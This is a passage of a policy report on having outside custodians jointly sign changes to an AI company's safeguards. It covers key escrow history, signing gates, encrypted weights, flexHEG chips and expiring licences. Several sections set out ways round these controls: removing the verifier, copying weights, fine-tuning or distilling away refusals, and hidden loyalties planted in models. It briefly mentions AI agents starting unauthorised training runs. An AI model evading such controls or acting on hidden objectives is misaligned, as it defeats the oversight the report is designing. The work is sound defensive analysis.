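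The template's provisions on independence are too loose for custodians. They let the agent subcontract its duties, so several custodians could rely on the same firm. They also let the agent do other business with either party, whereas custodians should not earn consulting fees from the company. The agent may resign for any reason on 60 days' notice. Custodians must be free to resign too, but they should stay until the group has approved a successor or a longer fixed period has passed.

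### Micali's trustees

Cryptographers and governments have applied escrow to keys, with the police in the customer's place. *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Micali, 1993) proposed a scheme that would let people communicate privately unless a court authorised a wiretap. Each user would create a key pair, split the private key into five pieces and give one piece to each of five trustees. The trustees could be federal judges, or a mixture such as the government, Congress, the judiciary and a civil-rights group. All five together could reconstruct the key for the police, but four would learn nothing about it.

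A criminal would want to give the trustees useless numbers, so Micali made each piece checkable. In his simplest version, the pieces add up to the private key. The toy arithmetic used for Feldman's check, where g is 2 and exponents wrap round at 31, can illustrate this. A user with the private key 13 could choose the pieces 2, 5, 9, 12 and 16, which add up to 44 and wrap round to 13. The user publishes 2², 2⁵, 2⁹, 2¹² and 2¹⁶, and each trustee confirms that their secret piece matches one of these numbers. The office that runs the public directory multiplies all five and gets 2⁴⁴, which equals 2¹³, or 8,192. If this is the user's public key, the office knows that the trustees can recover the private key, and it lists the user in the directory.

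Micali also described a version in which any three of the five trustees can reconstruct the key. The user splits the key separately for each of the ten possible groups of three, so each trustee holds six pieces. Under a 5-of-7 rule, this method would need 21 groups and 15 pieces per trustee, whereas Shamir's method needs one share per trustee.

Micali worried that a trustee might warn the suspect, so in another refinement he let the court disguise its request. The court multiplies an encrypted piece of the key by a random number, the trustee decrypts the product without learning whose key it concerns, and the court then removes the random number. The trustee does not judge the request and needs to know only that the order is genuine. A safeguard's custodians could not do their job without knowing what a request concerned.

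The police could also keep listening after the court's permission had expired, since they would have the whole key. Micali suggested that users could have a different key each month, so that the key released under an order for March would not decrypt messages from April. Custodians who approve one version of a safeguard file at a time limit their consent in a similar way.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. Denning, an outside reviewer of the programme, and Smid, its manager, describe the system in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994). Each chip had its own 80-bit key, split into two components with XOR, an operation that gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. For example, the components 0110 and 1101 give the key 1011. One component alone reveals nothing about the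 key, so both were needed to recover it (a 2-of-2 rule).

The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named NIST and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury as the two holders of the key components. An investigator with a wiretap would find the chip's serial number in the intercepted call and send both agencies a request. The request had to identify the source of the investigator's legal authority, and a government lawyer had to confirm that authority. The agencies would then supply their components for a special decryption device. The designers' eventual goal was to complete this process within two hours, but at first officers had to carry the components over on floppy disks.

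Like a commercial escrow agent, the agencies relied on someone else's signed statement, and they had no say in whether the wiretap was a good idea. The procedures stated that the agencies "shall release" the components on receiving the certification. NIST's official standard likewise defined escrow as handing something over once a condition is met, in this case proof of legal authority.

They were also both part of the executive branch. Splitting the keys protected them against a thief or a dishonest official in one agency, but much less against a government determined to misuse them. The administration seems to have recognised this objection, since NIST told the Senate that officials were looking at possible agents outside the Cabinet departments. Micali's mixture of trustees would have been more independent, but he conceded that in a totalitarian state the trustees might routinely conspire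 to reconstruct everybody's keys. Leighton (1994) noted in a sceptical MIT report that the government had acquired a licence to Micali's ideas.

Micali also objected that the factory could know each chip's whole key, which would make splitting it pointless. This is the trusted-dealer problem again. As precautions, according to Denning and Smid, officers from both agencies attended the programming in a secure room, and a program then erased the key data. But as with old shares, nobody could prove that no copy survived.

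The cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to bypass the agencies. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that the police needed for decryption, and the receiving chip checked it with a 16-bit checksum. By trying about 65,000 false blocks over about 42 minutes, Blaze could find one that the receiving chip accepted but the police could not use. Denning and Smid replied that this was too slow for live calls and that production devices would limit the number of attempts. Even so, the attack needed neither component of the key because it targeted the device that did the checking, which corresponds to the AI company's verifier.

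In September 1994, when Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not yet released any component for a real investigation. The word "escrow" came into use faster than the chip did, and by 1996 people were using it for many quite different schemes, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

### Access after an event, permission before a decision

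Using the same word for the seven custodians would be misleading, because they act at a different time and for a different purpose.

| | Source-code escrow | Clipper | Custody of a safeguard key |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do the holders act? | After the supplier fails | After a wiretap request | Before the company changes a safeguard |
| What do they judge? | Whether the conditions for release are met | Whether the request is in order | Whether the change is acceptable |
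| What if they do nothing? | The customer goes without the code | The police cannot decrypt the call | The old safeguard stays in force |

An escrow agent cannot stop a supplier from changing its own product, because the supplier keeps the original code and can issue a new version at any time. If the AI company put its model and pathogen filter in escrow, it could still loosen the filter the same day, and the agent would only hold a copy of the stricter one. Releasing that copy later could not undo the answers the model had given in the meantime.

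The contract could try to deter the company by requiring the weights to be released if it makes an unapproved change. But releasing them to customers or the public would give more people a dangerous model, which they could run without a filter. It would be safer to release them to an auditor who may examine the model but not distribute it. The company could still object, and the auditor might wait ten weeks under Escrow London's timetable.

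### Escrow for AI models

Several escrow firms now offer to hold AI models. Codekeeper can hold model weights, deployment settings, prompts and the workflows that connect a model to other software, and it copies them every day into storage that nobody can edit afterwards. Escode's *What is software escrow* lists a similar product that covers weights and the training settings needed to rebuild a system. EscrowSure, a South African escrow agent, argues in a promotional article on ITWeb, *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?*, that many organisations could manage without their AI systems for only a few hours.

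Escrow products protect customers against losing a service. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* recommends release conditions such as the sudden retirement of a model, a large price rise or a lasting fall in performance. The parties can add their own conditions, but none of the suggested ones covers a provider that makes its model less safe, and a customer might even welcome a looser filter.

Escrow is mostly unavailable for the most powerful models. Codekeeper says that customers cannot deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider, which is another form of the flow-down problem. When US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an escrow deposit could have given customers their own prompts and workflows to use with another model, but not Fable itself. Codekeeper uses the episode to promote escrow in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business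 that runs on AI*, but admits that an outdated or incomplete deposit leaves customers with a right to material they cannot use.

### An untouched reference copy

Escrow could still help the seven custodians by preserving evidence. Whenever they approved a change, the AI company would deposit the model's weights, the safeguard file and the software needed to run them. The escrow agent would compute a hash of each file, and the custodians would sign the list of hashes. An auditor could later hash the files on the company's servers and compare the results with the list. The auditor would need access to the servers themselves, because the company could otherwise show the auditor the approved model and run a different one.

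EscrowTech's file listings use the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, which are good enough to detect accidental damage. But researchers have made pairs of different files with the same hash under each function, so a dishonest company might prepare a strict version and a lax one with matching hashes. The agent should use a newer function such as SHA-256.

A mismatch shows only that something has changed. To find out whether the change matters, the auditor could use the full copy to run both versions on the same questions. If the approved model refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous questions about pathogens and the current one refused only 700, the safeguard would have weakened, even if the company described the update as a routine improvement. The custodians should keep the questions secret so that the company cannot train the model to pass. The agent would also have to rebuild the model at the start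 to check that the deposit runs, because the auditor could not otherwise use it for comparison.

Depositing a copy of the weights gives thieves another target. To reduce that risk, the agent could encrypt the deposit so that at least five of the seven custodians would have to act together to open it. The agent would have to do the hashing and the test run before encrypting the deposit, because nobody can tell an encrypted model from random data.

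The contract would also need different rules on updating and deletion. A customer who wants to restore a service needs the latest version, whereas the custodians need the old ones as well. Escrow London's template allows the agent to cancel the agreement if the supplier's bills go unpaid and the customer does not step in, and to delete the deposit 60 days later. The AI company should therefore pay for the storage in advance, and the agent should need the consent of five custodians before it deletes anything.

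## Which changes to an AI system a divided key could block

A deposit in escrow helps an auditor find a weakened safeguard after the company has installed it, while the custodians' signatures are meant to prevent the installation. The signatures can do this only if the safeguard is a file that a server must load, or an action that a machine refuses to carry out without approval. A pathogen filter fits that description, but AI systems also have safeguards in other places.

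### Six places for a signature

A developer shapes a model by choosing its training data and a target, often a written description of how the model should behave. Training produces the weights. When the model runs, the developer's software adds a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, to the start of every conversation. Filters, often smaller models, check users' questions and the model's answers. Access rules determine which customers are exempt from a filter, and the developer monitors for misuse across many conversations.

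| Where the safeguard is | What the custodians could sign | What five valid signatures would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and target | Hashes of the data and the target document, before training starts | Five custodians approved these inputs, though the company may have used others |
| Weights | A hash of each weight file | The server is loading the approved model |
| System prompt | The full text and the program that assembles it | The standing instructions are the approved ones |
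| Input and output filters | The filter models and their settings | The filters are the approved ones, though some traffic may bypass them |
| Access rules | The list of exemptions and who qualifies | Five custodians accepted each exemption |
| Monitoring | The settings for logs and alerts | The settings are the approved ones, though perhaps nobody reads the alerts |

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes claims about a model's integrity (these are the files), its provenance (this process made them from these inputs) and its properties (the model got this score on that test). A server can check integrity itself by hashing the files, but it has to rely on whoever made the claim for provenance and properties. The custodians' control is therefore strongest over the files a server loads and weakest over training, where the company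 could show them one set of data and use another. To sign for a training run with confidence, they would need an observer inside the company.

Custodians could probably keep up with changes to the system prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted nine logged updates across the prompts Anthropic had published for six Claude models. Those prompts did not apply to customers using Anthropic's API. They also reportedly left out descriptions of the models' tools, so custodians would have to see and sign the complete text.

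### Who approves changes now

Developers currently decide on these changes themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers, all of which include some form of accountability and a process for updates. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

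Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The trust must approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, who comment publicly on Anthropic's risk reports but have no power to reject them.

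Anthropic has used this freedom to revise its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. It issued four more versions by July. A divided key could not have prevented these revisions, because servers do not load policy documents. Custodians could only have refused to sign files that departed from the earlier promises.

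No developer appears to have given outsiders a key that its models need to run under new rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to unreleased weights, but as part of the company's own security programme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states. It would require two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them a "custodian", meaning a specially vetted member of staff. Such a rule restrains a single employee but not the management, who can tell both people what to do.

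### The Grok prompt

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that had circumvented its code review. It did not name the person or give technical details. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

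The company had blamed an unauthorised change before, when Grok briefly censored certain sources in February 2025, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI published Grok's system prompts but updated the public copy by hand, so it could differ from the prompt Grok was using. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI quoted a line from the system prompt that it considered partly responsible. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the published history. Willison recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

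A verifier on the servers would have rejected the May prompt because nobody had signed it. If one employee really acted alone, requiring a colleague's signature would have been enough to block the change, provided that nobody could skip the check. Outside custodians become necessary when the people who run the company want the change.

### What the gate should protect

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use very advanced AI to seize power. It concludes that the greatest threat to a developer's security comes from insiders, especially senior executives, who may already have permission to use a model without its safeguards or be able to demand it.

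One danger Davidson and colleagues describe is the guardrail-free model, which helps with any request. Companies may use such models in research without ever offering them to the public. A gate that covered only the public product would miss them, so an executive could leave the pathogen filter untouched and use an unfiltered model internally. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people's permission for access, logging all use, or not training such models. The seven custodians could apply the first idea by signing a permit for each project, stating who may use the model, for what purpose and until when.

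Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to show that even insiders with the greatest access would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet it alone.

Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to behave normally. They recommend hashing the weights immediately after training and storing the hash in several safe places. Hashing doesn't help if the weights already contain the loyalty. The signature requirement would then hinder correction of the compromised model, because removing the loyalty would change the hash and require five new signatures.

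The custodians should therefore have the model audited before they sign any weights, and the auditors need more access than the ability to question it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not.

### A signing gate step by step

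Suppose the pathogen filter gives each question a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks any that score 60 or more. Hospital laboratories complain that it blocks ordinary questions, and the AI company wants to raise the cut-off to 70. Each of the seven custodians has a complete signing key, and the verifier counts signatures.

1. An engineer changes the setting. A program then lists every file that a server would load, from the weights to the monitoring settings, with a hash of each. This list is called a manifest.
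2. The program hashes the manifest together with its version number, 42, and the hash of version 41. The resulting number identifies the whole system.
3. The company publishes the number, a summary in plain language and the date of the signing session. Details that would help an attacker go only to the custodians.
4. Each custodian recomputes the hashes and tests both versions. Suppose that refusals fall from 120 to 30 in 1,000 ordinary laboratory questions, while the model answers 26 of 1,000 dangerous questions instead of 20. The custodians have to decide whether 90 fewer needless refusals justify six more dangerous answers.
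5. Five custodians agree with the change and sign the number.
6. Before loading the files, each server's verifier checks for valid signatures from five different current custodians and a version number higher than the last. It also hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest. If any check fails, the server stays on version 41.
7. The company adds the number and the signatures to a public log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so removing an old entry would break the chain. The verifier rejects any version that is not in the log.

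CoSAI recommends signing the manifest instead of each file. With separate signatures, the company could combine a system prompt approved in March with a filter approved in April, even if the custodians had never tested them together. CoSAI also advises checking the files as late as possible, ideally just before the model goes from disk into memory, because someone could alter a file after an earlier check. Hashing a terabyte of weights at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, but a server can shorten this by hashing several files at once.

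The log would have prevented the mismatch in Grok's published prompts, since a prompt missing from the public record would not have loaded. But this works only if the log belongs to someone other than the company, or if the custodians regularly compare the latest hash they each see. Otherwise the company could publish one log and have its servers check another.

### Ways round the signing gate

The verifier is a program on the company's computers, so an administrator who can install software can remove it or lower the required number of signatures from five to zero. The custodians would not notice, because the altered server would answer questions like any other server. They could ask for an inspection, but the company could restore the verifier beforehand.

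A subtler bypass leaves the verifier in place but uses another program to add instructions to the prompt. The verifier misses these because it checks files when the server loads them, before the instructions are added. The manifest must therefore include every program that can alter a question, an answer or the prompt. A modern system may have dozens of these, so someone could easily omit one by mistake, or omit one deliberately and claim it was a mistake.

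The company can also copy the weights to a server that has no verifier. The signing gate doesn't encrypt the weights, so the copy works normally, and it has no filter unless someone installs one.

Developers also constantly produce new weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data, can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests and costs far less than training a model from scratch. The verifier would reject the altered weights, but a research server without a verifier would run them. Davidson and colleagues identify this as an unsolved problem because technical staff routinely fine-tune models. They suggest logging every fine-tuning run and automatically testing the resulting model, but note that someone could design the fine-tuning to pass the tests.

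Finally, an unaltered file can still behave unexpectedly. CoSAI states that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The custodians' approval is only as reliable as the tests they ran before signing, and all five signatures remain valid if a user later finds a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions.

The signing gate is useful against careless or rogue employees, much as the root zone's ceremonies guard against secret use of a key. It works against management only if someone else can inspect the servers without warning.

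### Encrypting the weights

A stronger version of the gate makes the weights unreadable until the custodians help decrypt them. It relies on attestation, in which a chip reports what software it is running and signs the report with a key the manufacturer built into it. For this design, the custodians need shares of a decryption key in addition to the seven complete signing keys.

1. The company trains the model inside secure enclaves. They encrypt the finished weights with a random key, then encrypt that key with the custodians' public key.
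2. When a server starts, its chip hashes the software and settings it has loaded, including the verifier and the manifest, and signs the result.
3. The server sends this report to computers run by the seven custodians, along with a new public key created inside its enclave.
4. Each custodian's computer checks that the report is recent, comes from a genuine chip and matches version 42, which five custodians have approved. It then applies its share to the encrypted random key and sends back the result, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
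5. With five results, the enclave recovers the random key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The custodians review each version once, and their computers then handle requests from thousands of servers automatically. When a server shuts down, it loses the random key and has to ask again. If each custodian's computer is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least three are down together for about 18 minutes a year. This would not affect servers that are already running.

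This design fixes the two simplest weaknesses of the signing gate. An administrator who deletes the verifier changes the hash in the chip's report, so the custodians' computers reject the system's request. Someone who copies the stored files gets only encrypted data.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar proposal called model locking. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and researchers could test the model in a secured environment, but nobody could deploy it elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. A company could loosen a filter on its own servers without moving the model, so the custodians would have to tie their key to an approved configuration as well as to approved hardware.

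### Limits of the encrypted version

An enclave protects the weights from the people who operate the server, but here those people also own the building, so they can open the machine, attach probes and take as long as they like. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the security claims for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. They also say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, which the AI chip should be able to do itself.

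For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society what most needed doing. Confidential computing, the general term for running software in enclaves, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Gekker and colleagues hope to make adequate facilities possible by 2028 or 2029, and warn that hardware features of this kind take years to develop. The rankings suggest that companies cannot yet simply buy the stronger gate. AI chips that accept only jointly signed rules would go further by building the check into the chip itself.

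Approved software can also leak what the enclave protects. Thiergart and colleagues describe composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to extract data. They want enclaves to run only signed and tested code, with no interactive programming inside them, and would physically limit how fast data can leave. At 100 kilobytes per second, for example, a terabyte of weights would take almost four months to copy. But that limit would also allow only about 500 people at a time to receive answers at 200 characters per second each, so it suits a model that a few researchers use internally much better than a public chatbot.

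The encryption is useless if a readable copy of the model exists elsewhere. The company might have kept one from before it introduced the gate, or one might remain on ordinary servers where the model was trained before it was encrypted. As with old shares, nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Even a properly encrypted model might escape the custodians' control if someone saved an enclave's state and restored it after the custodians had withdrawn their approval. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses the need to protect against this kind of cloning, and argues that attestation works best alongside institutions and other cryptographic controls.

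*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that hardware can no longer protect the weights once they leave the enclave, and proposes a second lock inside the model. A compact block of neurons serves as the key, and the model does not work properly without it. The developer confines later updates to this block, so the rest of the model stays locked. A thief who stole only that part might then be unable to use it properly. The lock would do little to restrain the company that trained both parts, and someone could copy the whole model from a server once the custodians had supplied the block.

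The hardest bypass to prevent is for the company to train a new model on servers outside the arrangement, where it never needs the custodians' key. It could even train the new model on the approved model's answers, a technique called distillation, and leave out the refusals. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) considers a related risk, that AI agents or rogue employees might start unauthorised training runs or secretly deploy a model inside the company. It recommends that developers have tools to detect large-scale misuse of computing power.

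Such tools would help the custodians only if outsiders could read the results, because the developer might be hiding the run. They would also detect the training of a new large model, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks, more easily than a fine-tuning run that uses a few chips for an afternoon. The contract should therefore put all servers that can hold a powerful model under the gate, including those used for research. An auditor would have to compare the company's chip purchases and electricity bills with the list of servers. Chips rented from a cloud provider under another company's name could still escape notice.

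Even if all this worked, the custodians could stop only the changes they recognised as harmful, and a government could order the company to switch the gate off.

### Urgent changes

The most practical objection to the gate is that outsiders could delay urgent repairs. If someone discovers on a Saturday night how to get bomb-making or pathogen instructions out of the model, the company cannot wait for five people to read a file. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce a caution from NIST's general security standard that organisations should consider the risk of two-person approval rules when public safety requires an immediate response. Requiring approval from five people at different organisations increases that risk.

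The usual reply is that the company should be able to tighten a safeguard by itself at any time, and should need signatures from a quorum only to relax one. A verifier can enforce this rule for simple settings. If the filter's cut-off falls from 70 to 65 and nothing else changes, the filter blocks everything it blocked before and more. The verifier can just as safely and automatically recognise closing an account, removing an exemption or switching the model off as tightening.

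Retraining a filter can tighten it in some areas and loosen it in others. Suppose version 42 blocks 974 of the custodians' 1,000 dangerous test questions, and a retrained filter blocks 985. The company presents this as a tightening. But the new filter catches 19 questions that the old one missed and lets through eight that the old one caught (974 + 19 − 8 = 985). If all eight concern the same toxin, the update has opened a serious gap while improving the total. A verifier cannot detect this from the files, and even a good set of test questions may not include those that would reveal the gap.

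The company can avoid the problem by keeping the old filter when it adds the new one. If the system blocks any question that either filter rejects, it blocks 993 of the dangerous questions and answers none that it blocked before. The verifier only has to confirm that the old filter is still there and that the new one can block questions but not change or approve them. The company can install the new filter on Saturday night and ask the custodians on Monday for permission to remove the old one.

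Running both filters causes more needless refusals. If the old filter refuses 30 of 1,000 ordinary questions and the new one refuses 25, with ten refused by both, the two together refuse 45. Hospital laboratories could tolerate that for a few weeks. Two filters also take more computing power than one.

This method does not work for weights or system prompts, because there is no reliable way to tell whether one set of weights or instructions is stricter than another. Both of Grok's unauthorised changes in 2025 show why a prompt cannot be judged by its form. An instruction to avoid certain sources looks like a restriction, but it can hide information the public should see. Every change to either should therefore need five signatures, however cautious it looks. If the prompt causes an emergency, the company can add a filter, switch the model off, or return to the previous approved version if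 the custodians have authorised it as a fallback.

The company could censor under the name of tightening, for example by adding a filter that blocks criticism of its own products. The public log should therefore record every unsigned tightening, and each one should lapse after 30 days unless five custodians confirm it, returning the system to the last version they approved. The company should also be free to withdraw a tightening sooner, because its engineers would hesitate to make a quick repair if undoing it required five signatures. However, three inattentive custodians could let a necessary repair lapse, so the rule works only if 30 days of reminders are enough to get an answer.

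### When loosening is urgent

Some emergencies call for a looser filter. During an outbreak of a new disease, the pathogen filter might refuse questions from laboratories trying to identify the disease, and each day of delay would matter. The custodians could agree in advance on one of several faster procedures for loosening the filter.

| Procedure | When the looser filter starts | Main weakness |
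|---|---|---|
| Delay: the change takes effect after 14 days unless three custodians object | Day 14 | Five absent or inattentive custodians let a bad change through |
| Expiring approval: three custodians allow the change for 72 hours | Within hours | The company has to win over only three custodians |
| Emergency power: the company acts alone and the custodians review the change within a week | At once | The harm may come before the review |

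Under the ordinary rule, three custodians can block a change by doing nothing, but with a delay they have to object. That would work well for routine changes that nobody bothers to sign. It is much less safe for dangerous ones, because a company that publishes its proposal just before a holiday may get its way without persuading anyone. A 14-day delay is also too long when responding to an outbreak.

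Expiring approval is fast, but it lowers the threshold from five signatures to three. If an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each custodian, as in the earlier model, the chance of capturing at least three of seven is about 0.38%, more than 600 times the chance of capturing at least five. The 72-hour limit contains the damage only if the company cannot keep renewing the approval, so a second period for the same change should need five signatures. When the approval expires, the verifier has to restore the stricter filter automatically. The model keeps running, so the company has no excuse for an override like the drilling of ICANN's deposit boxes.

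An emergency power with later review resembles that override most closely. The custodians learn what happened and can object, but they cannot prevent it. This may be acceptable if the change is easy to reverse and its effects build up slowly. Davidson and colleagues note that a single bad response from a military AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe. One complete answer about a pathogen could also be enough, and nobody can take it back.

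Expiring approval by three custodians seems the best of these procedures, provided it covers only filters and access rules. For the outbreak, the three could exempt verified public laboratories from the filter. No emergency procedure should allow the company to decrypt the weights outside an enclave or use a guardrail-free model, because someone could permanently copy the weights or obtain dangerous answers within those 72 hours. These actions should always require five signatures, even if the delay causes harm.

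## AI chips that accept only jointly signed rules

The AI company administers the verifier on its servers and can therefore remove it. Building the check into the AI chip would prevent this. The manufacturer would install the seven custodians' public keys in the chip, which would compute only under rules signed by at least five custodians. The company would own the chip but could not reprogram the part that checks the signatures.

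Even if the weights are encrypted, the company can still train a new model on servers outside the arrangement. Building the check into every powerful AI chip could also close this gap, because there would be no such servers.

### The flexHEG design

The most detailed plans are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a concept proposed by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can enforce a ruleset. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's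 owner to a quorum of states.

Suppose the AI company wants to run its model with a looser pathogen filter on such a chip.

1. The server sends the encrypted weights, the filter and the signed manifest to the guarantee processor, since there is no other way in.
2. The guarantee processor checks the files and signatures as the software verifier would.
3. If they pass, it decrypts the weights and lets the AI chip start. Otherwise it blocks the chip.
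4. If someone cuts into the enclosure to get round the guarantee processor, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys. It can also blow thousands of tiny fuses in the AI chip, which destroys it.

The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), includes a short program that accepts an update once k different authorised signers have signed it. The number of signatures required could depend on the update. Replacing the whole system might take a large majority, while changing a setting within a fixed range might take a smaller one, which would suit small changes to the filter's cut-off. An update could also change the list of signers, so the group could replace a custodian without opening the chip.

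The chip can verify that a filter is the approved one, but not whether the filter is good. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for security flaws, where the computation is the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

A company could adopt such a scheme voluntarily. In what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, an owner places chips under a ruleset for a fixed period and cannot withdraw them early. The AI company could bind its chips for two years and promise to renew six months before the end. If it failed to renew, everyone would have six months' warning before the commitment expired.

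### Voluntary updates and expiring licences

A chip that accepts only signed rules may still run old ones. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways of distributing updates. If updates are voluntary, the signers publish new rules and each owner decides whether to install them. Alternatively, the chip can require a licence that expires, perhaps after three months. Each licence states the oldest version of the rules that may still run, so an owner who ignores an update cannot use the next licence, and the chip stops when the current one expires.

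An expiring licence is also the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop signal, but blocking a licence would only make the chip stop sooner.

Licences can arrive by any channel, so the chip needs no internet connection. An owner with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for up to three months, but very short licences burden the people who install them. The chip needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back. If the chip counts its own processing cycles instead, an owner could leave it idle and use the saved computing time after the licence should have ended.

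### *Governable AI* and the weekly signature

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies signed rules to machines that an AI system controls, such as a car. A controller sits between the AI and the car's steering and brakes, and a program in it, the rule enforcement module, checks every command. If the AI orders too sharp a turn for the car's speed, the module substitutes the sharpest turn the rules allow.

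To change the rules, a signer takes the new rules file to an offline terminal and signs it with a private key that never leaves a USB device. Someone then copies the file and the signature to the car, where the module checks the signature before loading the rules. Wang and colleagues add an option that requires signatures from M of N authorised people, such as a majority of a parliament.

None of these steps checks an expiry date or a version number, so the rules stay in force until someone replaces them, and an old file with laxer rules would still pass. Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, because their adversary is an AI that acts through software and networks. The AI company's custodians, however, need protection against the people who own the machine and can take it apart.

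Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a much blunter device in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, had all signed an authorization that week. Buterin wanted to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if very advanced AI began to look dangerous. The signers would not need to define a dangerous computation. He calls this a stopgap because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

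| Proposal | Who signs | What happens if nobody signs | Can the signers single out one operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| flexHEG ruleset | All or most of a group of states | The old rules stay, or the chips stop when the rules expire | Not by name, but a rule can target a type of chip |
| flexHEG operating licence | One authority or several | The chip stops | Yes, if licences name the device |
| *Governable AI* | M of N authorised people | The old rules stay | Not by refusing to sign |
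| Buterin's weekly signatures | Three international bodies | All industrial AI chips stop within a week | No |

Buterin's proposal uses the same signatures for every device, so the signers cannot let one data centre run without letting them all run. He prefers this to legal shutdown orders, which could more easily end up exempting the military. The drawback is that the signers cannot punish one reckless company without also stopping hospitals and weather services that use the same hardware.

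*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third flexHEG report, shows how signers could target one state even with a common ruleset. They could agree on a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Major states would therefore insist on a veto. Aarne and Petrie say that a veto takes n − k votes when k of n signers must approve a rule, but it takes one more. If five of seven signers must approve, blocking a rule takes three votes.

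### When custodians refuse to sign

Suppose the AI company's chips contain the seven custodians' public keys and now run version 42 of the rules. If version 42 is permanent, three custodians can keep it in force by refusing every replacement. The model keeps working, and even all seven acting together cannot stop it.

The custodians also cannot impose a stricter version, because the company can decline to install it. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet because, without forced updates, owners accept only changes that give them more freedom, so the rules can only loosen. Flaws in the original rules may also remain, since nobody can make an owner install the fix.

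Suppose version 42 needs a new licence every 90 days, and each licence must carry five signatures. The company installs a licence on 1 January 2027, and three custodians then refuse to sign the next one. Every chip stops on 1 April. These three could previously only freeze the rules, but they can now shut down the company and demand concessions unrelated to pathogens.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to make the current rules easier to extend than to change. In their basic design, all the approvers must sign new rules, but a majority can extend the old ones. The custodians could likewise keep requiring five signatures to change the rules but require fewer to extend them.

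| Signatures needed to extend the current rules | Custodians who can stop the chips by refusing | Custodians who can keep the old rules running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |

The arrangement in the last row almost removes the danger of a shutdown, but it could let someone keep chips running on outdated rules. Five custodians might approve a stricter version 43 while the other two stay loyal to the company. One of those two could then secretly extend version 42 for chips in a hidden data centre, and the chips could not detect that version 43 existed.

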